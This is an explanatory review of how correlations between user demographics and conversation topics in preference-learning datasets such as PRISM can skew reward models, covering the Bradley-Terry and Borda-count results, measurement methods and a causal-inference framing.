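# Spurious correlation between user demographics and conversation topics in preference-learning datasets

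## Preference datasets and the claim about topics and demographics

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more AI responses and a label showing which response somebody preferred. Developers use these datasets to train language models on what people consider a good answer. In many of them, the person who picks the better response also wrote the prompt, and people of different ages, countries and occupations write about different things. This creates a topic-demographic correlation, in which the topic of a prompt partly predicts who judged the responses. The worry is that a model will learn the views of whichever group supplies most of the labels on a topic, and express those views to everyone who raises it.

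*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example with doctors. Medical experts ask more questions about niche topics, a language model answers such questions with a lot of jargon, and experts tend to like the jargon. Suppose a patient asks a model trained on these preferences whether her new heart drug is safe with the one she already takes. She gets an answer fit for a cardiologist because cardiologists are the people who usually ask such questions, even though nothing she said about herself called for it.

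The patient is hypothetical, but in released models the topic of a conversation does sometimes override information about the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) describes a simulated conversation in which a male user talks about clothing design and Google's Gemma 2 9B comes to infer that he is a woman. The paper does not trace this behaviour to preference data, and stereotypes in ordinary web text could equally explain it.

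### How preferences become a reward

Preference datasets differ in whom they ask and how. For HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, who usually compare two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four responses. PRISM, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), records the most about its raters. Its 1,500 participants filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked with language models on topics of their own choosing and rated the replies. Each rating links to a user profile, which is the recorded attributes of the person who gave it.

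These choices show up in the labels, which depend on the annotator and the question asked as well as on the two texts. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to score how strongly responses validate the user's claims. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the more validating response was preferred 23.4 percentage points more often than the less validating one in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points less often in Community Alignment.

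Developers rarely use the labels directly. They first train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number for how good the response is. A second stage of training then pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. The usual bridge between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′,

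P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where r is the reward and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

In the question about heart drugs, suppose the answer in cardiologist's language, y, has a reward of 1.5 and the plain answer, y′, has a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge will pick the technical answer 73% of the time. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the judge picked the technical answer and 1.31 if she picked the plain one, in which case the training step narrows the gap between the two rewards.

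The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. If the answers had scored 11.5 and 10.5, the prediction would still be 73%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to both rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A reward model can therefore learn from its comparisons that technical answers beat plain ones when the topic is cardiology, but not that cardiology is a good topic, because both responses are about cardiology and any bonus for the topic cancels. Similarly, it could learn that one political slant beats another when the topic is abortion.

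### One model for everybody, or a model that knows the user

The reward r in the formula above does not take the user as an input. Most reward models have this form, so when patients and cardiologists disagree about the same pair of answers, no single pair of rewards can be right for both. Training produces a compromise in which each group's weight depends on how many of the labels it supplied. If cardiologists wrote most of the cardiology prompts, the compromise on cardiology is close to their preferences, and the model cannot tell that a user is a patient unless the prompt reveals it.

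Developers can instead supply the user profile as an input, making the reward r(x, y, u), where u represents the user. For example, one prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026) gives a language-model judge the user's basic demographics and a record of responses the user previously preferred, and instructs it to use this information when judging new responses. Such a model could learn one rule for cardiologists and another for patients, rather than a compromise between the two.

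If cardiologists judge nearly all the cardiology prompts in the training data and patients judge nearly all the recipes, the topic predicts the label about as well as the user's profile does. A model that ignores the profile and uses only the topic would fit the data almost as well as one that uses the profile, and its accuracy on more data of the same kind would not reveal this. Its errors would appear on mismatched test cases, which pair a kind of user with a kind of prompt that such users rarely or never had in training, such as a patient with a cardiology question.

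The two designs therefore fail for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do little for the other. Randomly assigning prompts to people removes the redundancy between demographics and topics that can mislead the personalised model, but the single model would still have to average over people who disagree. Random assignment changes the weights in that average, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that differences between users still affect the rewards even when prompts are random.

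The two designs should also be judged by different standards. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) proposes that a reward model should give a response the same score whoever the user is. In its experiment, three reward models scored one response to each of 127 questions under seven user conditions. The responses were written without any user profile. All three models' scores changed substantially with the user label, which explained between 7% and 30% of the variance, but the direction of the change differed. One model gave its highest scores when the user was distressed, and another gave its lowest scores for the same user. This is a failure if the model is meant to apply one standard to everyone. A personalised model is meant to change its scores with the user, but the opposite directions make it hard to believe that all three models' scores reflected what such users want.

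The experiment used only one response per question, which is a reason to discount the result somewhat. If the user label shifts the score of every response by the same amount, the shift doesn't affect which response wins, and the Bradley-Terry formula leaves it undetermined. The result could therefore reflect either this harmless offset or a real change in preference.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) comes closer to separating them. It reports how the reward model's score for the same response changes when only the demographic attribute in the prompt changes. Responses written for prompts with a white user scored 0.331 higher under the white prompt than under the black one. Responses written for prompts with a black user also scored higher under the white prompt, but only by 0.153. If the reward model simply added a fixed amount for white prompts, the two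 differences would be equal. The gap means that it gives higher scores to responses tailored to the demographic in the prompt, and so pushes the language model to tailor them. A model with no separate input for a user profile can therefore still respond to the user's demographics, at least when the prompt mentions them.

### The claim in PERSONA

The best-known statement of the worry that conversation topics correlate spuriously with user demographics comes from *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), a test bed for aligning language models with people who hold different values. It consists of simulated people, called personas, and the responses they would prefer. The prompts come from PRISM, but the researchers drew personas and prompts independently, so neither predicts the other.

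They write that if a dataset copies the joint distribution of demographics and topics from real data, models could "learn to map certain topics to the demographic which engages the topic the most". Such models would then give that group's opinions whenever the topic came up. They call this superficial alignment. They wanted to evaluate the whole range of opinions on a topic, and perhaps to teach a model to ask users what they think.

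Castricato and colleagues present all this as the reason for "a deliberate design choice", and they warn only that the effect "could" occur. Their experiments measure how much single attributes sway a persona's choices, how well language models and human participants agree when they play the same persona, and which ways of prompting a model yield better personalised answers. None of the experiments tests the warning by comparing a model trained on correlated data with one trained on independent data. People who cite the paper for the existence of the effect are therefore citing a hypothesis, which is sensible and follows fairly directly from how reward models learn but needs evidence from elsewhere.

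The hypothesis also depends on three conditions all being true. The topics groups ask about must differ enough to matter. The groups must also prefer different answers on those same topics, because a model that learned the cardiologists' preferences would do no harm if patients shared them. Finally, the model must either lack better information about the user or rely on the topic despite having it.

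Referring to the demographic that "engages the topic the most" is also a little imprecise, because a small group can raise a topic far more often per person than anyone else and still supply few of its labels. If a group makes up 2% of participants and raises a topic five times as often as the rest, it contributes about 9% of the labels on that topic. A single reward model would mostly learn the preferences of the people who supplied the other 91%. A group's influence on the model depends on its share of the labels, which reflects both how many of its members the dataset's makers recruited and how often those members raise the topic.

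### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Castricato and colleagues say they do not want models to rely on spurious correlations. A correlation is spurious when it holds in the data for some reason other than one thing influencing the other. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly. Men's ratings will then make it look as if men dislike GPT-4, though they may have no objection to it on subjects that everybody asks about.

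The correlation between users' demographics and the topics they raise is usually real. In PRISM, for instance, participants in the United States raised abortion more often than those from any other region. The spurious correlation is between the topic and the preferred opinion. Raising abortion doesn't cause a user to hold an American view of it. The two are correlated in the data because the user's background influences both what the user asks and which answer the user prefers. This makes background a confounder, as expertise is in the medical example.

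A model that exploits a spurious correlation relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in data built differently. The standard example is length. People often prefer longer answers, and reward models then favour length even where it doesn't help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest agreement as another example. When users make many claims that happen to be right, judges correctly reward responses that agree, and the model may learn more generally that agreement earns reward.

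Shortcuts can also involve the people behind the labels. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset and compared how well it ordered each pair of responses when the pair was in the training set and when it wasn't. On Community Alignment, the model did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to bring in less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model memorises this trait through the users' prompts and preferences. However, they found no difference in topics between these users and the others. The result is therefore evidence that reward models pick up traces of who judged the responses, but not that they do so through topics. The method also finds only associations,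 so it doesn't show what the model computes.

Researchers often check for a shortcut by training a deliberately limited model on the suspect feature. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, does this for writing style. One simple classifier sees only the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "of", and another sees only features like length and punctuation. If either could reliably pick out the preferred response, a reward model might be passing the test on style alone. The paper also reports that the reward models' preferences persist when the responses are paraphrased.

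The same method doesn't work for topics. Both responses answer the same prompt, so a classifier that is given only the topic can't distinguish between them and would be 50% accurate, even in a dataset where topic and opinion are perfectly correlated. The shortcut is to associate a topic with a kind of response. Detecting it requires keeping the topic and the responses fixed and changing the user.

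### Two meanings of "superficial alignment"

The term that Castricato and colleagues use already had another meaning. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, according to which a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. Alignment then only teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough, so the researchers collected 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with responses in one consistent style.

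"Superficial" in that hypothesis describes how little alignment has to change, which helps anyone with a small budget. In *PERSONA* it describes a defect: the model matches a topic to the opinions of the group that discusses it most and ignores what it knows about the user. *PERSONA* doesn't cite *LIMA*, and the two ideas are independent, since a model could learn a great deal in fine-tuning and still give every patient the cardiologist's answer.

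Evidence about *LIMA*'s hypothesis therefore shouldn't count as evidence about the worry in *PERSONA*. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models fine-tuned on *LIMA*'s 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, and the task-specific models did far better on that task. This result is a problem for *LIMA*'s hypothesis but has no bearing on the worry in *PERSONA*, because one of the tasks was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose right answers don't depend on who is asking.

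## How far conversation topics depend on who is asking

Spurious correlation between user demographics and conversation topics is a concern only if different groups ask about different things. PRISM, which supplied the prompts for PERSONA, is a good dataset for checking whether they do.

### How PRISM collected its conversations

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants, all English-speaking crowdworkers, in November and December 2023. They were born in 75 countries, but nearly half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, where the researchers wanted samples that roughly matched the census. About 65% were White and 59% had a university degree. Of the 1,500 people who took the survey, 1,396 went on to have 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

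The instructions asked each person for two unguided conversations, two about values and two about controversy. Participants could raise anything in an unguided conversation. A values conversation had to be about something important to them, such as work, religion or family, and a controversy conversation had to be about something people would disagree on "in your community, culture or country". For each conversation, participants chose the type, wrote an opening prompt and received up to four responses from randomly selected models. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a score from 1 to 100.

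### Which topics went with which people

Kirk and colleagues identified conversation topics from the opening prompts alone, because a model's replies influence what a person writes next. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for prompts of similar meaning. They then compressed each list to 20 numbers and ran an algorithm that finds dense clusters of prompts and leaves out those that don't fit in any. The resulting 22 topics ranged from recipes and job searches to abortion and covered about 70% of the prompts.

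They then calculated an over-representation factor for each group g and topic t:

over-representation = (N_gt / N_t) / b_g,

where N_gt is the number of prompts on the topic from that group, N_t is the number of prompts on the topic from everyone, and b_g is the group's share of the sample. A factor of 1 means that the group raises the topic exactly as often as its size would suggest.

PRISM contains 286 prompts about gender and LGBTQ+ identity. Women wrote 168 of these (59%) but made up 48% of the sample, so they were overrepresented by a factor of about 1.2. Non-binary participants wrote 14 (4.9%) but made up 1.4% of the sample, a factor of 3.5. Relative to their number, non-binary participants wrote by far the most prompts on the topic, but women wrote twelve times as many in total.

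These factors look at one attribute at a time, so a difference between regions could really be a difference in age or religion. To separate them, the researchers fitted a regression for each topic:

y = α + gender + age + birth region + ethnicity + religion + conversation type + error,

where y is 1 if the prompt is on the topic and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient estimates how much more likely a group is to raise the topic than a reference group, with the other attributes held fixed. The reference groups include men, 18- to 24-year-olds and people born in the United States.

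Of the 638 coefficients for identity, 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level. If identity made no difference, about six would be significant by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. People over 55 asked about elections and travel more often than the youngest participants did, and about relationships and finding a job less often. Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants did.

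The 73 significant coefficients are more than chance would plausibly produce, but they don't represent 73 separate differences. Americans are the reference group for region, so their unusual interest in abortion alone makes the coefficients for almost all the other regions significant on that topic.

Some of the labels are also misleading. In the regression, participants from the Middle East were especially likely to discuss the Israel–Palestine conflict, but 94% of these participants were from Israel, and PRISM collected its data within weeks of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. A model trained on this dataset to represent Middle Eastern opinions on the conflict would therefore learn mostly Israeli opinions.

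Overall, however, identity predicted topic poorly. The regressions explained 3% of the variance on average, ranging from 0.8% for questions about AI to 11% for managing relationships, and even these figures include variance explained by conversation type.

Even when demographics explain little of the variance in conversation topics, one group can supply most of the labels on a topic. Suppose that older people make up half of a sample and ask about travel in 6% of their prompts, while younger people do so in 2% of theirs. Age then explains only about 1% of the variance in whether a prompt is about travel, because so few prompts are. Yet older people supply three quarters of the labels on travel prompts, which is the figure that matters for a reward model.

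### Similar prompts from different people

Kirk and colleagues also found that people from different backgrounds often ask almost the same thing. They linked prompts with very similar meanings into small neighbourhoods and discarded any written by a single person. This left 273 neighbourhoods with an average of 3.8 prompts each, or about 13% of all prompts. (The paper's figure of 3.4% is the number of neighbourhoods divided by the number of prompts.)

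They used entropy to measure how mixed each neighbourhood was by gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region. Entropy is zero when everyone is in the same category and rises as people spread more evenly across categories. Compared with random groups of the same size, 84% of the neighbourhoods were at least as mixed, allowing for a 99% margin. One of these consists of 14 prompts asking whether God exists, half from religious participants and half from non-religious ones.

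This is evidence against a strong correlation, but two things weaken it. First, the largest neighbourhoods are greetings, including one with about 60 prompts that amount to "Hello", and there is little reason to expect greetings to vary with demographics. Second, the paper describes the margin as the expected range for a random group. If that is correct, nearly all the neighbourhoods should have fallen within it without any correlation, so 16% outside it is a lot.

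Region accounts for most of the shortfall. Regional entropy was 13% below the random benchmark on average, compared with 8% for gender and at most 2% for age and ethnicity, while religion was slightly more mixed than expected by chance. In the largest uniform neighbourhoods, mostly White participants from the United States discussed gun laws, and White participants from the United Kingdom discussed Scottish independence, Brexit and British elections. Smaller ones covered treaties with indigenous peoples in Australia and New Zealand, and national politics in Latin America.

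People who asked the same thing did not always like the same answer. In 40 cases, two or more participants happened to rate an identical response to an identical prompt, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. When one participant rated the same response twice, the scores differed by only 6 points. Three people who asked whether God exists and got the answer "yes" scored it 71, 17 and 17.

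Part of the 35-point gap may come from people using the slider differently, since some rate everything generously. There are also few cases, and many are greetings. They show that individuals disagree about the same answer, but not that demographic groups do.

Most topics in PRISM correlate weakly with user demographics, but a few that are tied to a particular place correlate strongly. No demographic group was the only one to raise any of the 22 topics. A personalised model trained on PRISM would therefore have at least some examples from different kinds of people on each broad topic, though perhaps not on a narrow one like Scottish independence.

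### How the instructions changed the topics

Conversation topics depended more on what the researchers asked for than on who the participants were. Of the 44 coefficients for conversation type, 37 (84%) were significant. When asked for controversy, participants wrote more prompts about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict, and when asked about values, they wrote more about relationships, jobs and religion. When free to choose, they tended to ask about recipes, travel and popular culture. Climate change was the only topic that did not vary significantly with conversation type.

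Everyone received the same instructions, so these effects alone do not tie any topic to any group. But they fill the dataset with subjects people disagree about, which makes any existing correlation more likely to matter. The controversy instruction may also have strengthened the correlation, because people invited to describe disputes in their own country will describe different ones in different countries. The regression can't show whether this happened, because it estimates one effect per group and topic across all three types of conversation.

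### Comparing which models groups prefer

Differences in topic can distort comparisons of which language models different groups prefer. Kirk and colleagues found that Zephyr 7B ranked highly in controversy conversations but not in unguided ones, and that the reverse was true of Claude 2. A group that had more controversy conversations would therefore seem to prefer Zephyr.

Some participants did not have exactly two conversations of each type, so the researchers built a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, in which each participant has the same number of each type. Balancing removes differences in conversation type but not differences in topic within a type. An American who argued about gun laws and a Chilean who argued about Chilean politics both had a controversy conversation, but a model that answers better on American law than on Chilean politics would please the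 American more than the Chilean.

On the balanced subset, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. The African result is weak evidence because only 118 participants were born in Africa, and the researchers found that rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people were very noisy. They also compared men's and women's scores for the same model on the same topic, which comes closer to the right test, but many of those comparisons include only a few people.

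The same confounder can affect studies that use PRISM conversations as clues to a user's identity. These studies put a conversation before a test question and check whether the model's answer depends on who wrote the conversation. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) controls for the conversation type and for the model the person was talking to. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) holds the writer's other demographic attributes fixed but does not control for what the messages are about. If its models answer differently after women's conversations than after men's, the reason could be a difference in topic.

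### Chatbot use outside PRISM

PRISM paid people to talk about their values and controversies, but topics also seem to vary between groups in ordinary use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages from OpenAI's consumer users. People with typically feminine first names sent relatively more messages about writing and practical guidance, while people with typically masculine names sent more requests for technical help, information and images.

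Occupation made a large difference to what people asked about. Technical help accounted for 37% of the work-related messages from people in computing jobs, 16% from engineers and scientists, and about 8% from everyone else. Adjusting for age, gender, education and other characteristics changed these gaps only modestly. PRISM's regressions do not include occupation, so they may leave out one of the stronger links between people and topics. The example of the cardiologist and the patient also involves this link.

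Conversation topics also differ between countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 crowdworkers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Religion emerged as a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. Finance and earning money made up 17.7% of conversations in India but 3.3% in Nigeria.

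These comparisons are somewhat rough because the researchers clustered each country's conversations separately and then matched the clusters by keyword. The countries' samples also differed in gender and age. In India, 77% of participants were men and the median age was 25, while in Brazil 55% were women and the median age was 32.

Gender differences within each country were much less clear. Women in India used ChatGPT for coursework more than men did (26% of conversations against 18%), and men in Brazil discussed programming and technology more than women did. Almost no other gender gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study could easily have missed real gaps of moderate size, because the Pakistani sample included only 50 women and the number of conversations per person ranged from a few to hundreds.

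The two studies show that topics vary with occupation and probably with country in everyday use. Neither recorded which responses people preferred, so they can't show whether the groups want different answers.

### Measuring the dependence in any dataset

The over-representation factor describes one group and one topic. Mutual information summarises a whole dataset, by measuring how much knowing the topic of a prompt reduces uncertainty about the group its writer belongs to:

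I(T; G) = Σ p(t, g) log₂ [p(t, g) / (p(t) p(g))],

where p(t, g) is the share of all prompts that are on topic t and come from group g, and the sum covers every pair. The fraction in brackets is the over-representation factor, with the group's share of prompts in place of its share of participants. Mutual information is therefore the average logarithm of that factor. It is zero if topics and groups are independent, and 1 bit if two groups that write equal numbers of prompts have no topics in common.

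Mutual information is an average over all prompts, so it can be low even when one topic is much more informative about user demographics than the rest. In the travel example, dividing prompts into travel and everything else gives a mutual information of only 0.008 bits, because 96% of the prompts are about something else and provide little information about age. The average over the travel prompts alone is 0.19 bits. Audits of preference datasets should therefore report the figure for each topic as well as the total.

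Mutual information estimated from a limited number of prompts tends to be above zero even when topics don't depend on user group, because some groups will raise some topics more often by chance. Shuffling the user profiles and recalculating shows how much mutual information to expect by chance. The shuffle should keep each person's prompts together, because people tend to return to the same interests.

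A classifier that predicts the user profile from the prompt alone does not need a list of topics, so it can pick up differences that broad categories miss. Its accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the largest group. In PRISM, guessing that everyone is White is right for 65% of participants. A more informative measure is the classifier's loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct group. On average over new users, this gives a lower bound on the mutual information between prompts and groups:

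I(prompt; G) ≥ H(G) − loss,

where H(G) is the entropy of the groups. For two groups of equal size, H(G) is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.9 bits would mean that prompts carry at least 0.1 bits of information about the group. The test prompts must come from people who were not in the training data, or the classifier may simply recognise individuals.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) had the language model Kimi infer seven attributes, including age, gender and religion, from each PRISM conversation, and compared its guesses with the users' true profiles. Kimi received whole conversations, including the assistant's replies, so its guesses could draw on more than the user's prompt.

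A classifier can succeed at this task without relying on topic. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) asks a model to predict a user's country and gender from past conversations, and the sample answers in its instructions rely on remarks about German railways and about being a father. A personalised model has good reason to use such remarks, because they are information about the individual user. The shortcut is a problem when a prompt reveals nothing about the user except an interest in its topic. One can measure that part of the dependence by training a second classifier on the topic label alone and comparing its loss with that of the full-prompt classifier.

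## How the correlation changes what a model learns

The effect of a topic-demographic correlation depends on whether the reward model receives the user profile. An invented example illustrates both cases. Groups A and B are the same size. On one topic, everyone compares the same two responses. Members of A prefer response 1 with probability 0.8, and members of B prefer it with probability 0.3. In the correlated version of the dataset, people write their own prompts, and A writes 90% of the prompts on this topic. In the independent version, the researchers assign prompts at random, so each group judges half of the prompts on this topic.

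### When the model does not receive the profile

Without a profile, the model must make one prediction for everybody. The training penalty is smallest when that prediction equals the share of labels that favour response 1, which for topic t is

P(1 preferred to 2 | t) = Σ p(g | t) P(1 preferred to 2 | t, g),

where p(g | t) is the share of the topic's prompts that come from group g and the sum covers all groups. The correlated data give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Under random assignment p(g | t) is just p(g), the group's share of the population, and the result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. In the Bradley-Terry formula these correspond to reward gaps of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 and ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20.

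The weight p(g | t) is the group's population share multiplied by its over-representation factor on the topic, which is 1.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B. Random assignment only sets both factors to 1, so the result is still an average that describes neither group. Members of group B prefer response 2 in 70% of cases, but the model they get still leans slightly towards response 1.

The 0.55 figure may not be the better one. If group A also makes up 90% of the people who raise the topic after release, a model that always gives response 1 suits 75% of the people who ask. In that case, the independent data give more weight to people who will rarely raise the topic.

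*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they depend on. If poorer students wrote most of the prompts about paying for college, self-written prompts would protect them, because most of the preferences on that topic would be theirs. Assigning prompts at random would remove that protection, since most of those preferences would then come from high-income customers. The correlation does clear harm when the model is supposed to represent everybody's opinions, as Castricato and colleagues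 intended, or when the people who ask about a topic later differ from those who asked about it in training.

### What optimisation does to the gap

A reward gap matters through the second stage of training, which raises the reward while penalising drift from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal outcome of that stage:

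π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the final model and β is the strength of optimisation. (Many papers use β for the penalty instead, which is the reciprocal.) If the starting model gives the two responses equally often, the final model gives response 1 this often:

| Strength β | Correlated data (gap 1.10) | Independent data (gap 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 55% |
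| 5 | 99.6% | 73% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 88% |

At β = 5, a model trained on labels with a 75% majority for response 1 gives that response almost every time, while a model trained on labels with a 55% majority still gives response 2 about a quarter of the time. Much stronger optimisation removes this difference, because most labels in both datasets favour response 1. The difference would persist if the average probabilities of preferring response 1 fell on opposite sides of 0.5. For example, if members of B preferred response 1 with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the averages would be 0.73 and 0.45, and strong optimisation would produce opposite answers from the two datasets.

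Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the labels. DPO still averages over annotators. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with enough data, DPO increases the probability of the responses that a randomly chosen annotator more often prefers to the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair before training, which makes the problem worse. In the invented dataset, Response 1 wins the vote in both versions, so the vote removes the benefit of random assignment.

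### Borda count, with different voters for each topic

With three or more responses, a single reward for each usually can't reproduce every pairwise share. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what training does instead. They use the term hidden context for information that affects the preference label but is not given to the reward model, such as the annotator's income in the Pell Grant case. Their theorem says that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count:

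BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a preferred to b),

where the sum covers all n responses b, and a's comparison with itself counts as a half. The Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers a to another response. It takes its name from an election method in which every voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it.

The theorem holds because, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate must match its actual one. If the predicted rate were lower, raising the response's reward would reduce the penalty. Raising a reward always raises the predicted win rate, so a response that wins more often on average must have a higher reward than one that wins less often. The theorem allows a small regularisation term, which makes the match slightly inexact but doesn't change the ranking. It assumes unlimited data, comparisons between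 randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give each response any reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the central identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and state the theorem separately for each prompt. In that form, each prompt is a separate election whose voters are the people who tend to write such prompts.

Changing who votes can change which response wins, even if everyone's preferences stay the same. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, 30% rank them b, c, a, and 10% rank them c, b, a. If a first choice earns two points, a second choice one, and a last choice none, a averages 1.2 points and b averages 1.3, so b wins although 60% of people prefer a to b. Suppose the people who like a best raise this topic twice as often as everyone else. They then cast 75% of the votes, and a wins with an average of 1.5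 points against 1.19 for b.

Unlike the idealised reward models, real ones use a single network to score every prompt, so labels on one topic can alter the rewards on another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, training can rank two responses the wrong way round even if every annotator agrees on which is better. The votes on cardiology could similarly affect the rewards on related medical topics that patients raise more often.

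Reward models also don't average disagreement as neatly as the formula predicts. A pair that splits people 55 to 45 should get a small gap, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gaps on disputed pairs resembled those on pairs with high agreement, even when the reward model had trained on every annotator's label. Ideal training would therefore produce the gaps of 1.10 and 0.20, but an actual model might learn a much larger gap from the 55% majority.

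Some evidence suggests that networks learn different standards for different prompts. HH-RLHF combines comparisons that annotators judged for helpfulness with others that they judged for harmlessness, and the labels don't record which standard was used. Siththaranjan and colleagues noticed that reward models trained on both parts could infer the standard from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. To hide the standard, they had to use GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data with the opposite one. The two kinds of prompt are very different, so this is weaker evidence about subtle differences in topic. The models also learned something useful from this correlation, since most developers want responses to harmful requests judged for harmlessness.

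The labels alone are also not enough to tell whether the model is averaging over a disagreement. A 50–50 split could come from people who hardly care or from two camps with strong opposing views, and Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per annotator isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mixture of preferences under some conditions on how preferences vary.

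### When the model receives the profile

A model that takes the profile as an input can learn a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for group A and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 for group B. These values are the same in the correlated and independent data because the number of people in a group doesn't change how they choose, so with unlimited data the correlation would not harm this model.

Of 1,000 labels on the topic, B supplies 500 in the independent data and 100 in the correlated data, which gives standard errors on B's preference of about 2 and 5 percentage points respectively. Both are small enough to show that B prefers response 2. If B wrote only 1% of the prompts, there would be 10 labels from B and a 15% chance that at least half of them favoured response 1. If B wrote none, the data would contain no direct information about B's preference on the topic, and the model's answer for B would depend on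 how it extrapolated from other topics and other people.

### The causal account

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar frame the problem as one of causal inference. They treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the preference label as the outcome. Each person has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′) for every prompt x and pair of responses y and y′, which is the label they would give if shown that combination. The data contain these outcomes only for the few combinations each person saw.

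The paper presents two causal diagrams, one for users who write their own prompts and one for randomised prompts. In both, the prompt influences the responses, the prompt and responses determine how rewarding the user finds each option, and those rewards determine the label. The user's context C, such as being a medical expert, also affects the rewards because experts want different things. When users write their own prompts, C affects the prompt too, which makes it a confounder. Randomising the prompts removes C's effect on the prompt but not its effect on the rewards.

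Unconfoundedness is the condition that a person's potential outcomes are independent of the prompt and responses that person receives. If it holds, and every combination of texts has some chance of occurring, then

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the share of the whole population that would prefer y to y′ (a label of 1 means that y won), and the right side is the share in the data. In the invented example, the left side is 0.55. The right side is 0.55 in the independent data and 0.75 in the correlated data, so the correlated data has a confounding bias of 0.20.

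A dataset that records C offers a way round this. The condition then only has to hold among people with the same value of C, and one can estimate each group's preference separately and, if a single figure is needed, reweight the groups to their population shares. This requires overlap, the condition that every kind of user has some chance of rating every kind of prompt:

0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′ | C = c) < 1.

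Both conditions are hard to meet in practice. A demographic profile may not capture everything in C. For example, a patient who asks detailed questions about drug interactions may have lived with heart disease for years and may like technical answers more than most patients do. Patients' labels on cardiology would then misrepresent patients in general, however many labels were collected. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that users' real objectives are usually unobserved. Randomly assigning prompts to users has an advantage over adjusting for the profile, because it breaks the link between the prompt and all of the user's characteristics, including unrecorded ones.

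Literal overlap is unattainable with free text, since most prompts occur once and at most one user scores each pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore ask for overlap in latent features, a short list of properties that capture everything about a text that affects the reward. These include properties of the prompt, such as its topic or type of task, and properties of the response in the context of the prompt, such as correctness, tone or length. Patients then don't need to have rated the question about heart drugs, as long as some of them have rated cardiology questions with each relevant mix of technical and plain answers.

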